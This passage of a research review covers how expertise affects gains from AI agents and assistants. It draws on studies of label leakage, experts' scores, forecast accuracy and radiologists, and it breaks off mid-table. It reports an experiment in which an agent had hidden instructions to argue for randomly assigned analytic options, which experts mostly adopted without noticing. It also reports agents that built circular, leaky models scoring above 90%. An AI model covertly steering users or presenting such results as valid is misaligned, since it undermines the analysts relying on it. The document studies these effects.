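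Some decisions in an analysis, such as which records to drop, can change the answer. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, points out that someone who hands a data analysis to an agent still has to understand which methods it used, which files it opened and whether repeating the work gives the same results.

Domain knowledge seems to help people succeed when an AI agent does the work. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the person achieved their goal and the record contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices succeeded in 15% of sessions and people rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%, so most of the improvement came with a working grasp of the subject. But Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was how precisely a person worded requests, which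 is a skill with AI tools. Everyone had the agent, so the figures measure how well people did with it, not how much they gained from it.

### A model that predicts its own assumptions

Ma and colleagues watched people direct an AI agent on a task where the obvious approach gives a worthless answer. The 20 participants were professionals at one large technology company. They each had 30 minutes and used GitHub Copilot running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company had used the same task to assess candidates for data scientist jobs, who had several days and no AI.

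The participants had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave the company. The dataset described people's working habits, such as weekly hours in meetings and on email, but didn't record who had left. The instructions mentioned this gap and asked participants to deal with it.

An agent given only the instructions still produces a model, by inventing the missing column showing who left. For example, it might label everyone with few meetings and little email as a leaver, then train a model to predict those labels from meeting and email hours. The model learns the agent's rule and scores above 90% for accuracy. That score measures only how well the model copied the rule, and it would be just as high if the rule had nothing to do with why people leave. Data scientists call this label leakage.

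A careful analyst could build a stand-in column from information not given to the model, label it as simulated, and ask for real departure records before anyone relies on the accuracy figure. The problem is hard to notice because the notebook (a file that combines code, results and explanation) looks finished, and the main warning sign is that the result looks good.

### Finished notebooks and understood notebooks

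Ma and colleagues scored each person's work on completeness, validity and understanding. Completeness measured whether the notebook contained the four things the task asked for: a recommended method, working code, example results and a discussion of how the model would run in practice. Validity measured whether the notebook dealt with the missing column, simulated it sensibly and avoided two kinds of leakage. Understanding measured whether the person could afterwards explain the model, including how they had simulated the missing column and whether the result was circular.

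The researchers split the participants at the widest gap in their self-rated expertise scores, which gave eight experts and twelve novices. The completeness averages below are reconstructed from the gap and group averages the paper reports.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 44% | 58% |
| Validity | 59% | 50% |
| Understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Ran the whole analysis and produced example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
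| Could explain what their model used to predict | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Trained a model that had label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Novices' notebooks were about 15 points more complete than experts', but experts scored more than twice as high on understanding their own work. No novice scored above 60% on understanding, though three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three, a data scientist, gave the work to three subagents (agents started by the main one), looked at none of their intermediate reasoning and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

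None of the 11 participants whose models had label leakage noticed it. Only two participants, both data scientists, recognised or deliberately avoided the problem.

The groups are too small to show that experts and novices differ, since the margin of error is roughly 35 points either way for both the completeness gap and the understanding gap. The expertise scores are self-ratings that partly reflect how often people use AI. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Their study had no group working without the agent, so the results can't show whether experts or novices gained more from it.

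### Hands-on and hands-off work

How people worked with the agent predicted their results more clearly than their expertise did. The table groups them by how they began.

| How they planned the work | People | Experts among them | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted in the instructions | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and broke the task into parts | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |

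One designer sent only two messages, the first containing the whole brief and the second asking whether the notebook met the requirements. The notebook scored 100% for completeness, but the designer scored zero for understanding. At the other extreme, a data scientist scored 100% for understanding with a notebook that was 12.5% complete.

The researchers also rated how much of the decision-making each person kept, on a five-level scale. People who kept more tended to have less complete notebooks (a rank correlation of −.59) but understood them better (.73). They had only 30 minutes, so reading the agent's work left less time to extend it. With a full day, a hands-on analyst might finish too, so the trade-off may be smaller in ordinary work. The time limit could also explain why experts did better in Anthropic's Claude Code data but did not finish more here.

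Hands-on work is less clearly linked to validity. Graders skipped any validity item that didn't apply, so a notebook with no trained model could not lose points for leakage. Most people who explored the data first did not come close to finishing, which may have kept them from losing validity points.

Being hands-on was also not enough without knowledge of the subject. Another designer asked the agent sensible questions throughout the session, such as how to treat employees who might leave after the data ends, but built nothing and could not recall the details afterwards. All four people who criticised the agent's method in detail when reviewing its work were experts.

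Novices also overestimated their involvement. Before the session, everyone used the same five-level scale to rate how much control they usually kept when working with AI. During the session, novices kept about one level less control than they had reported, and none kept more. Experts' ratings were about right on average. The ratings described people's usual work, so an unfamiliar task may explain some of the gap. Even so, researchers who rely on people's own reports of how closely they supervise an agent could easily misclassify novices.

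Before the task, participants rated how far they trusted AI with data science and how comfortable they were handing such work over to it. Those with more trust finished more confident in their output (.68), more engaged (.62) and more satisfied with the AI (.53), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. They also showed better understanding, though this could be because they tended to be more expert (.51). So a manager can't tell from an analyst's confidence whether a notebook is sound or circular.

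### Judgement calls with no right answer

Label leakage is a mistake that a second data scientist could point out, but many choices in an analysis have two or more defensible answers. Researchers usually measure overreliance by counting how often people accept wrong AI advice, and underreliance by counting how often they reject right advice. Neither count is possible when the choice is between reasonable options.

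*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, avoided this problem by randomising the advice. The study recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code estimating whether a subsidised advisory service had made the farms of a fictional cooperative more productive, then recommended either extending the service to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted an improvement of about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report.

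The participants faced five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with both options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
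| How to weight them | Each farm equally | By how much each produces |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

These choices can determine the result. Suppose a cooperative has 80 small farms that grow 20% of its crops and 20 large farms that grow the rest, and advice raises productivity by 6% on small farms and 1% on large ones. Counting each farm equally gives an average gain of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5%, which is above the board's threshold. Weighting by production gives 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2%, which isn't. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the average gain per farm and the second measures the gain across the cooperative's total production.

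For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance if they had ignored the agent. Equivalently, they chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The agreement rate is half of 1 plus this difference, or (1 + 0.72)/2 = 0.86.

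Even people who had already taken a side often switched when the agent disagreed with them. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than people the agent agreed with.

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain, at 17 points (*p* = 0.069). Most of its influence probably came earlier, through the four analytical decisions, which shaped the estimate participants saw before choosing a recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the options the agent had favoured on those decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

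IT之家 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. Domain knowledge may still offer some protection. All 50 participants were practitioners, so the trial could not compare them with novices, and it was too small to detect moderate differences among them.

The 86% also isn't evidence that the participants did bad work. The agent gave real reasons for options that a competent analyst could choose, and a person with no strong view may sensibly accept a good argument. In their written justifications, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may not have noticed the agent's influence, or they may have adopted its arguments and seen no need to credit it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave both possibilities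 open. Either way, asking analysts how much they relied on an agent would have missed most of its influence.

The study has other limits. KIberblick notes that the team registered its analysis plan after the first 17 people had started, and an ordinary agent has no hidden instruction to argue for one side. But an ordinary agent's default choices can still affect the results. Nesta, a British innovation charity, asked an agent to run the same kind of survey analysis in two programming languages. The agent reported effects on individuals whenever it used R and effects on the whole population when it used Python, apparently because different software packages are popular in each language. In another of Nesta's reanalyses, the agent's choices changed the main estimate by up to 100%. Nesta's own analysts had noticed that the data violated the method's core assumptions, but the agent didn't notice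 in any run.

If many analysts use the same agent, their results can agree simply because the agent makes the same default choices for each of them. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had AI models repeat a finance experiment that 164 human teams had already done. The models used a narrower range of methods than the teams, and their estimates were shifted on complex tasks. If ten analysts each accept an agent's default, their results may look like ten independent confirmations, although they all depend on the same choice.

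This matters for document research too, because some of the bank task's category questions had more than one reasonable reading. Scoring against an answer key treats only one reading as correct, so part of an apparent gain or loss in accuracy may come from analysts adopting the AI's reading.

According to IT之家, the researchers suggest that agents present the strongest case for both options or ask for the analyst's view first. Asking first may not be enough, given how many people switched after taking a side. Turner recommends standing instructions that make the agent state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. These ideas are sensible, but the trial did not test them.

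### When is the work finished?

Speed gains are usually measured by how long people take to hand in their work. By that measure, the people who pasted in Ma and colleagues' instructions were very fast, since their notebooks were 82% complete after half an hour. But 11 of the 15 models participants trained were circular. Someone would have to discover this later, and measurements of the session would not include that time.

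Checking later is not easy either. After the main task, Ma and colleagues had participants review a flawed notebook without AI. Participants caught many errors visible in the text. For example, 70% noticed that the analysis wrongly left out everyone who didn't use the software it was about. But nobody noticed that the text interpreted a correlation of practically zero (−0.005) as negative. Finding that error required comparing a sentence with a number, as an analyst must when checking an AI answer against a bank's report.

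AI can't yet do this checking reliably. Two participants had agents criticise each other's work or check it against the requirements. Both ended with complete notebooks, but neither learned about the leakage. The researchers used a language model to help with grading, and most of their corrections to its scores were for problems it had missed, such as leakage.

The strongest evidence that agents save time on sound work comes from Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial. According to IT之家, analyses without AI took a median of 90 minutes, and 55% had serious flaws in method or code. With the agent, the median was 65 minutes and 6% had serious flaws. If people had to redo every flawed analysis from scratch, a sound one would take about 90/0.45 = 200 minutes without AI and 65/0.94 = 69 minutes with it. But all 50 participants had the agent, so this comparison was not randomised, and the people who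 worked without AI may have differed in other ways.

The 6% also includes only errors that a reviewer can identify, not defensible choices that the analyst never thought about. The agent saved 25 minutes at the median, so an analyst who then spent half an hour reconsidering the four analytical decisions would have finished later than someone working alone.

The evidence is less clear on whether people check less as they get used to agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 software developers before and after agents began contributing to their projects. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but so did those of 228 developers on projects without agents. Awan therefore attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Some developers in the comparison group may have used AI in other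 ways, which would hide part of any effect of agents.

A fairer test of speed would measure the time until the analyst can defend the result. Ma and colleagues recommend that employers and teachers ask people to justify their choices and answer follow-up questions, instead of judging only the finished file. In their task, a simple follow-up question could have been where the leavers in the data came from.

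## Why does the same tool help one analyst more than another?

Whether analysts ask a chatbot one question or direct an agent, they end up with an answer to accept or reject. Their gain depends on how often the AI is right and on what they do with its right and wrong answers. The formula below combines these factors using invented inputs. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Unlike the earlier example about judging AI drafts, it accounts for analysts who turn a right answer into a wrong one.

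Final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*dr*

Here *a* is the chance that the AI's answer is right, and *f* is the chance that the analyst replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When the AI is wrong, *d* is the chance that the analyst notices, and *r* is the chance that they then find the right answer. The first term covers the right answers that the analyst keeps, and the second covers the wrong answers that the analyst corrects.

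Skill with AI tools mainly raises *a*, because well-worded questions retrieve better passages. Domain knowledge mainly raises *d* and *r* and lowers *f*. It can also raise *a*, since an analyst who has never heard of financed emissions will word questions about them poorly.

Suppose an expert working alone gets 75% of questions right and a novice gets 40%, and each corrects the AI's wrong answers at that same rate.

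| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Spoils a right answer (*f*) | 5% | 10% |
| Notices a wrong answer (*d*) | 50% | 10% |
| Then fixes it (*r*) | 75% | 40% |
| Accuracy alone | 75% | 40% |
| Accuracy with an AI that is right 60% of the time | 72% | 56% |
| Accuracy with an AI that is right 80% of the time | 84% | 73% |

With the weaker AI, the expert accepts a correct AI answer 57% of the time (60% × 95%) and corrects a wrong one another 15% of the time (40% × 50% × 75%). The total of 72% is 3 points below what the expert achieves alone, a small loss like analyst C's in the bank task. With the better AI, the expert gains about 9 points. The novice gains 16 points from the weaker AI and 33 from the better one. The AI has to be right at least 65% of the time for the expert to gain anything, compared with 42% for the novice.

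Raising *a* by one point adds 0.86 points to the novice's accuracy and 0.58 to the expert's, because the expert would have corrected some of those answers anyway. On these numbers, learning to ask better questions helps the novice more, contrary to the claim that AI skill is of little use to people who can't judge the output.

Checking the AI's answers does not help the novice. With the weaker AI, a novice who checks gets 56% right but would get 60% right by accepting every answer, because novices change more right answers to wrong ones than they correct. The expert's checking improves on the AI's own accuracy as long as the AI is right less than about 88% of the time.

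### Where the time goes

The same approach works for time:

Time with AI = asking + checking + (share of answers redone × time needed alone)

The expert rejects half of the weaker AI's wrong answers, and these rejections make up 20% of all answers. The expert also turns 5% of the right answers into wrong ones by redoing them. If redone answers are right 75% of the time, the expert must be rejecting 20% of the right answers, which is another 12% of all answers. The expert therefore redoes 32% of the questions. The same calculation gives 14% for the novice.

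The table adds a careful version of the expert, who spends a minute longer on each check and notices 90% of wrong answers instead of 50%. It also adds invented times, in minutes per question, for work with the AI that is right 60% of the time.

| | Hurried expert | Careful expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Asking | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Checking | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
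| Redoing rejected answers | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Total with AI | 1.64 | 2.96 | 1.84 |
| Time saved | 0.36 | −0.96 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy gain | −3 points | +9 points | +16 points |

The hurried expert saves little time because asking and checking alone take half as long as doing the work. The careful expert takes nearly a minute longer with AI than without it but is much more accurate. If a study measured only their time and not their accuracy, the hurried expert would seem to use AI better.

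Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how much time a mistake must waste to cancel the time AI saves. Over 100 questions, the hurried expert saves 36 minutes but makes three more mistakes, so using AI is worthwhile only if each mistake takes less than 12 minutes to fix. The careful expert spends 96 extra minutes but makes nine fewer mistakes, which is worthwhile if each mistake takes more than about 11 minutes to fix. For the BCG consultants' brand case, Lijo puts the break-even point at about 48 minutes per mistake, a little longer than the case took to solve without AI. A wrong recommendation to a client would normally do far more harm than the loss of 48 minutes.

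Experiments support the idea that AI saves people less time on work that is already quick. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, AI slowed people down on five of 24 simple tasks, such as naming the colour that white and black make. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people used an assistant that misled them to find answers in videos. They were 1.5% slower than people without an assistant on short videos but 24.1% faster on long ones. The researchers suggest that some participants grew suspicious and spent time checking, which would use up all the time saved on a short video but only part of it on a long one.

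Good writers also seem to take longer over AI drafts. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that, among workers who applied for jobs with a cover-letter generator, 68% of the weaker writers averaged less than a minute between generating a letter and sending it, compared with 51% of the stronger ones.

Newcomers to a subject can spend longer questioning an AI tool. *HiPaper* (2026), a study of an AI tool for searching academic literature, found that people on familiar topics collected most of their papers early and then moved on to combining them. On unfamiliar topics, they kept searching and switched between collecting and combining. A novice may therefore need several questions where an expert needs one, which would reduce the large saving the table shows for novices.

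### When attention runs short

The careful and hurried experts have the same knowledge and differ only in how much time they spend checking. A heavy workload can force a careful expert to hurry. If a busy day cuts the expert's chance of noticing a wrong answer from 50% to 20%, their accuracy with the weaker AI falls from 72% to 63%.

The largest study of financial analysts, *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026), offers some evidence for this. It examined reports by sell-side analysts, who work for brokerages and publish earnings forecasts and investment advice. The data consist of 46,853 pairs of a report and a company it covers, from January 2022 to October 2024. In December 2023 the financial-data platform FactSet launched Mercury, an AI assistant that answers questions from FactSet's databases and makes charts. The study compared how reports that cited FactSet changed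 after the launch with how other reports changed, adjusting for differences between analysts, brokerages and companies.

After the launch, the FactSet reports drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods. Across all reports, an average of 29% appeared within three days of a company's earnings announcement, and the FactSet reports became about 3 percentage points more likely to do so. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' recent forecasts for the same company, by 0.157 standard deviations of those analysts' errors.

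Analysts with heavy workloads accounted for most of the loss.

| Sign of a heavy workload | Change in accuracy, heavy | Change in accuracy, light | *p* for the difference (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows more companies than the median analyst | −0.174 | +0.044 | 0.029 |
| Works in a small team | −0.191 | −0.020 | 0.069 |
| Revises forecasts for two or more companies that day | −0.205 | −0.066 | 0.092 |

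Xue and colleagues attribute this to limited attention. AI makes information easy to find, but the analyst still has to verify it, decide what matters and turn it into one forecast. An analyst who follows 30 companies has little time for that, and more material makes it harder. All three comparisons are consistent with this explanation, but only one is significant at the 5% level, even with a one-tailed test.

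The researchers also trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict earnings from the information in the reports, company accounts and recent forecasts. Its accuracy didn't fall after the launch, which they take as a sign that the information was still good and people had trouble processing it. This is limited evidence because the model also used the latest quarterly earnings and the average of other analysts' forecasts, so it could have predicted well by ignoring any poor information Mercury added. Stronger evidence is that the positive and negative signals in the FactSet reports predicted later earnings as well as they had before the launch.

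Conflicting information explains little of the loss. The FactSet reports contained slightly more mixed signals about whether earnings would rise or fall, and forecasts were less accurate in reports with more mixed signals. But multiplying the two estimates (0.016 × 0.256) gives a loss of only 0.004, under 3% of the total. If attention is the cause, most of its effect must come from something other than mixed signals, perhaps because busy analysts check less.

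The study's main weakness is that Xue and colleagues observed whether reports cited FactSet, not whether analysts used its AI. A report could cite the platform for a share-price chart that has nothing to do with Mercury. By the end of its 2024 financial year, FactSet reported over 50 clients in its preview programme for AI products, so many analysts who cited it may not have used the AI. There is some indirect evidence that others did, since reports citing FactSet read more like AI-written text after the launch and reports citing rival platforms showed no similar changes.

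The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the reports in the FactSet group may have changed in ways the adjustments missed. A report with more charts and tables has more places to cite the platform, which could inflate the gains in richness.

*AI-powered Analysts* found the opposite effect on accuracy. Analysts at brokerages that had integrated AI more deeply issued more accurate forecasts, especially analysts with less experience of the company they were forecasting. The researchers attribute part of the improvement to AI reducing decision fatigue, the decline in judgement after many decisions in a row. AI may reduce fatigue when it takes over routine reading but strain attention when it gives analysts more to read. Neither study assigned AI at random, so brokerages that invest in it may also differ in other ways.

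### What experts choose to hand over

Analysts can protect their attention by giving the AI only some of the work. Christ, Kim and Yip (2025) surveyed 190 sell-side analysts and interviewed over a dozen for *Artificial intelligence in the equity research industry*. Of those surveyed, 56 used AI to summarise text and 37 to collect text, images or audio, but fewer than 3% used it mainly to produce independent forecasts. One interviewee used ChatGPT to learn about an industry before covering a company in it. Some had seen AI tools summarise information incorrectly, and 55% of those surveyed were concerned about accuracy or bias.

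The experts Siu and Fok studied divided their work in a similar way, delegating searching but not interpretation. In the formula, this means using AI where *a* is high and working alone where it is low. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half.

| | Works alone | Uses AI on everything | Uses AI only where it is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
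| Expert | 75% | 72% | 79% |
| Novice | 40% | 56% | 56% |

Choosing well when to use the AI adds 7 points to the expert's score but less than 1 to the novice's, because the novice does about as well alone as with the AI on the questions where it is weak. These figures assume that each person does equally well alone on the questions where the AI is strong and those where it is weak.

Interviews by Ma and colleagues suggest that experts decide how much to leave to AI partly by how familiar the work is. One data scientist said that in daily work they now read summaries instead of code, but that they would do more of the early work by hand with an unfamiliar dataset. Another worked hands-off throughout, saying, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." A third found it hard to go back and understand an analysis that AI had built from the start, and said they would know where to look if they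 had explored the data themselves.

Novices often had less choice about handing the work over to AI. A designer who trusted AI less than any other participant said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to."

### Which parts are observed?

The bank task comes closest to a direct observation of *a*. In it, the three analysts got between 53% and 68% right with unchecked AI running on a 2024 model. The two-ability results suggest that *a* may also vary between users of the same AI.

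The best measurements of *d* and *f* come from experts who rated teaching videos with AI help. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the AI's ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the smaller errors and 55% of the largest. But they rarely changed their own ratings, even when they had recognised a problem with the AI's. Noticing an error and acting on it are therefore separate steps, as the formula assumes. This also means the 10% is closer to the share of right answers people doubt than to the share they spoil.

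The brand case gives a rough estimate of *d* for consultants. Without AI, 84% of consultants solved it, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4. If GPT-4 was always wrong, and consultants who rejected its answer then solved the case as often as those without AI, the group with GPT-4 rejected its answer about 84% of the time (0.71/0.84). The same calculation gives 71% for consultants who also saw the prompting overview, so the overview may have lowered *d*. If GPT-4 was sometimes right, both estimates would be lower.

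The claim that domain knowledge raises *d* is partly an assumption. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten experts identified incorrect AI answers about research papers without being told what to look for. Some of these errors would be hard for an outsider to see, such as an answer that compared older and newer studies in general terms but missed the main advance the paper described. But the study had no comparable figure for novices, and in the employee-attrition task, hands-off work left even some experts unable to explain their own models.

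The values of *r* are the weakest part of the worked examples, because they assume that people fix the AI's mistakes as often as they would answer any question correctly. The questions the AI gets wrong are probably harder for people too. If the expert fixes only half, rather than three-quarters, of the wrong answers they notice, accuracy with the weaker AI falls from 72% to 67%.

### If the AI becomes much more accurate

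Newer models are already far better at finding clearly defined facts. Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model from late 2026, write 140 briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and it made no errors. If *a* rose to 98% and the analysts behaved as before, the expert's accuracy would be 94% and the novice's 88%, both below the 98% they would get by accepting every answer. The expert's lead would shrink from 16 points with the weakest AI to 6, and nearly all of the remaining lead would come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

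Knowing when to leave an answer alone would therefore matter more, and noticing errors would matter less on the average question. Skill at asking would also improve the answers less. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that a person still has to specify what they want, even if a computer can check the result perfectly. In the bank task, someone would still have to decide what counts as reporting financed emissions.

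Subject knowledge probably keeps its value longest on questions that require institutional knowledge. Cao's *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* found that an AI analyst predicted stock returns better than most human analysts, especially where information was plentiful and transparent. People did better where institutional knowledge was crucial, such as when analyzing companies in financial distress.

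People may also check less as the AI improves, which the worked examples ignore. In Lijo's mathematical model, if someone knows the AI's error rate and checks only as much as is worthwhile, better AI saves time but leaves the error rate of the finished work unchanged, until the AI is good enough not to check at all. Someone who overrates the AI works faster but less accurately. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer instead of people. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when told that drafts were wrong 3% of the time, and in none when told the true rate of 30%.

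It is hard to know when to stop checking an AI's drafts. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to deal with once the draft has gone out, Lijo calculates that checking is worthwhile until fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is that low, an employer would need about 350 checked drafts of the same kind of work without an error. The people checking them would have to know the subject well enough to recognise errors, because otherwise finding none would be very weak evidence that the drafts were correct.

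## Which reported differences could be errors of measurement?

Some of the reported differences in how much analysts gain from AI may come from the way researchers measured performance. The most common mistake makes weak performers appear to gain more than others even when a tool helps everyone equally.

### How luck creates a false pattern

Suppose AI raises every analyst's accuracy by exactly 10 points. Solo accuracy averages 60%, and true ability varies between analysts with a standard deviation of 15 points. A researcher measures each analyst's solo accuracy with 20 questions. With so few questions, luck alone gives a score a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or about 11 points. The share of the variation in scores that is real is therefore

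15² / (15² + 11²) ≈ 0.65.

If analysts average 60% without AI, one who scores 70% is probably only about 6.5 points better than average. The other 3.5 points are luck, which won't carry over to the next questions. If AI adds 10 points for everyone, this analyst should score 60 + 6.5 + 10 = 76.5% with it, an apparent gain of 6.5 points. By the same reasoning, an analyst who scored 50% should reach 63.5%, an apparent gain of 13.5 points.

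This is regression to the mean, which distorts gains when researchers use one solo score both to identify strong analysts and to set the baseline for measuring gains. The table shows how the false pattern fades with more solo questions. The last column assumes that researchers split the analysts at the median and that scores follow a bell curve.

| Solo questions | Share of variation that is real | Error in the gain of someone 10 points above average | Extra gain the weaker half seems to have |
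|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | −5.2 points | 18 points |
| 20 | 65% | −3.5 points | 10 points |
| 40 | 79% | −2.1 points | 6 points |
| 160 | 94% | −0.6 points | 1.5 points |

With 20 questions, then, a researcher would report that weaker analysts gained 10 points more than stronger ones, although everyone gained the same.

### Removing the false pattern

The simplest remedy is a separate pre-test. The researcher ranks people by one solo test and measures their gains against another, so luck on the first test can't affect the gains. Without a pre-test, the researcher can use half the solo questions to rank people and the other half to compute gains, then swap the halves and average the results. Riedl and Weidmann used a similar method when they rated how well people's messages took account of what the AI knew. To predict the AI's reply to one question, they used a person's average rating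 on all the other questions, so the rating and the reply shared no text.

A control group also works if the researcher splits it into strong and weak scorers in the same way. Its members take both tests without AI, which shows how much strong and weak scorers' results would have changed anyway. Fitzpatrick and colleagues used this comparison at the Irish central bank and found that strong staff, whose scores fell when they used AI, still did better than similar staff without it.

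After these corrections, noise can still make a real pattern look weaker than it is. Suppose analysts who are truly 10 points better without AI gain 5 points less from it. If a test of only 10 questions measures their skill, those who score 10 points above the mean are truly 4.8 points above it on average, so they gain only 2.4 points less. Dividing 2.4 by 0.48, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, recovers the 5 points but also roughly doubles the margin of error.

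Statistical models can also shrink each person's measured gain towards the average, with noisier measurements moving further:

adjusted gain = average gain + reliability × (measured gain − average gain)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in gains that is real. The three bank analysts gained about 16 points on average. If true gains vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate of B's gain falls from 41.7 points to about 28, and the estimate for C changes from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of about 4. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the estimates are a gain of about 36 for B and a loss of about 2 for C. Three people are too few to show which standard deviation is right, so the size of B's gain and whether C gained or lost are both uncertain.

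### A test with 140 radiologists

Testing whether a trait predicts gains from AI requires many people who each work both with and without it. The best example is *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), which analysed chest X-ray readings by 140 radiologists. Reading an X-ray with AI resembles the last part of the bank task, in which an analyst looks at evidence, sees the AI's answer and decides what to record.

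Of the 140 radiologists, 107 read 60 cases once each, half with AI and half without. The other 33, from a hospital group in Vietnam, read the same 60 cases four times, once for each combination of with or without AI and with or without the patient's history, with two weeks between sessions. For each case, the radiologists gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that each of 15 findings was present, such as a broken rib or fluid around the lungs. When they had AI, they could also see its probabilities. The researchers took the average judgement of five chest specialists as the truth and measured how far each answer was from it. A radiologist's gain is the amount by which AI reduced this error.

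The average gain was about 0.1 points, while radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14. Individual gains ranged from −1.3 to +1.4 after shrinkage. Yu and colleagues split the radiologists by their actual gains to see how much a perfect predictor could explain. The upper half gained 0.47 points and the lower half lost 0.36. This 0.83-point gap is a benchmark for any trait that might predict gains, but it doesn't prove that gains vary, because splitting people by their own gains guarantees a difference.

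The researchers then tried to predict gains from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. They fitted the prediction on half of the radiologists and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The radiologists predicted to gain less gained 0.09 points, and those predicted to gain more gained 0.07. None of the three traits predicted overall gains by itself either. Previous AI use was linked to gains on one of the 15 findings, but the link disappeared after the researchers corrected for the chance results expected from so many tests.

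Each of those two averages has a margin of error of about 0.32 points. The traits could therefore have a modest effect, but not one close to 0.83. Previous AI use was also only a yes-or-no survey answer, which is a poor measure of skill with AI tools.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether radiologists who were less accurate alone gained more. At first they used the same cases to measure a radiologist's solo error and gain. Each extra point of solo error seemed to go with 0.31 points more gain, which looks like strong evidence of levelling. They then showed why this slope is misleading:

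apparent slope = (Cov(true gain, true solo error) + Var(noise)) / (Var(true solo error) + Var(noise))

Var is the variance and Cov is the covariance, which measures how closely two quantities move together. If everyone gains the same amount, the covariance is zero, but the slope is still positive because the noise remains in the numerator. In the example with 20 questions, the slope would be about 0.35.

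To remove the noise from the numerator, they left out one case at a time, measuring the gain on that case and solo error on the radiologist's other unassisted cases. They then corrected for noise in the denominator by dividing by the share of the variation that was real. The slope was still positive but no longer statistically significant. A modest levelling effect could still exist, but the first analysis would have led them to report a strong one with great confidence.

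Radiologists who were accurate without AI were also accurate with it. The AI's accuracy on a case predicted gains better than any of the radiologists' traits did. When the AI's probability estimate was within 20 points of the truth, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases where the estimate was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by about 17 points.

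### Why other studies of image reading still find levelling

Other researchers still report that less experienced readers of medical images gain more. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) reviews studies of AI that looks for broken bones. Trainees, junior doctors and emergency physicians generally gained the most, while experienced radiologists gained less accuracy but sometimes read images faster. AI narrowed the gap between the two groups but did not close it.

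The review describes patterns without combining the results statistically or scoring the quality of each study. Some of the studies used sets of X-rays with far more fractures than a hospital normally sees. But regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the differences, because a doctor's job, unlike a score, doesn't change from one test to the next.

Both findings could be right. The 140 participants in the chest X-ray study were all radiologists, and experience may matter little among specialists but a lot between specialists and doctors from other fields. The AI also has to help before it can help some people more than others. In the chest X-ray study it barely reduced the average error, while the fracture tools generally helped people find more fractures. The chest X-ray study therefore doesn't show that experience is irrelevant to analysts, whose AI tools have often produced large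 gains.

### Having the tool and using it

Researchers often randomise access to an AI tool, but people decide for themselves how much to use it. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 first-year customer-service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave about half of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. These workers could send the suggested text, edit it or ignore it. The researchers ranked workers by their average customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial.

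| | Weakest fifth | Strongest fifth |
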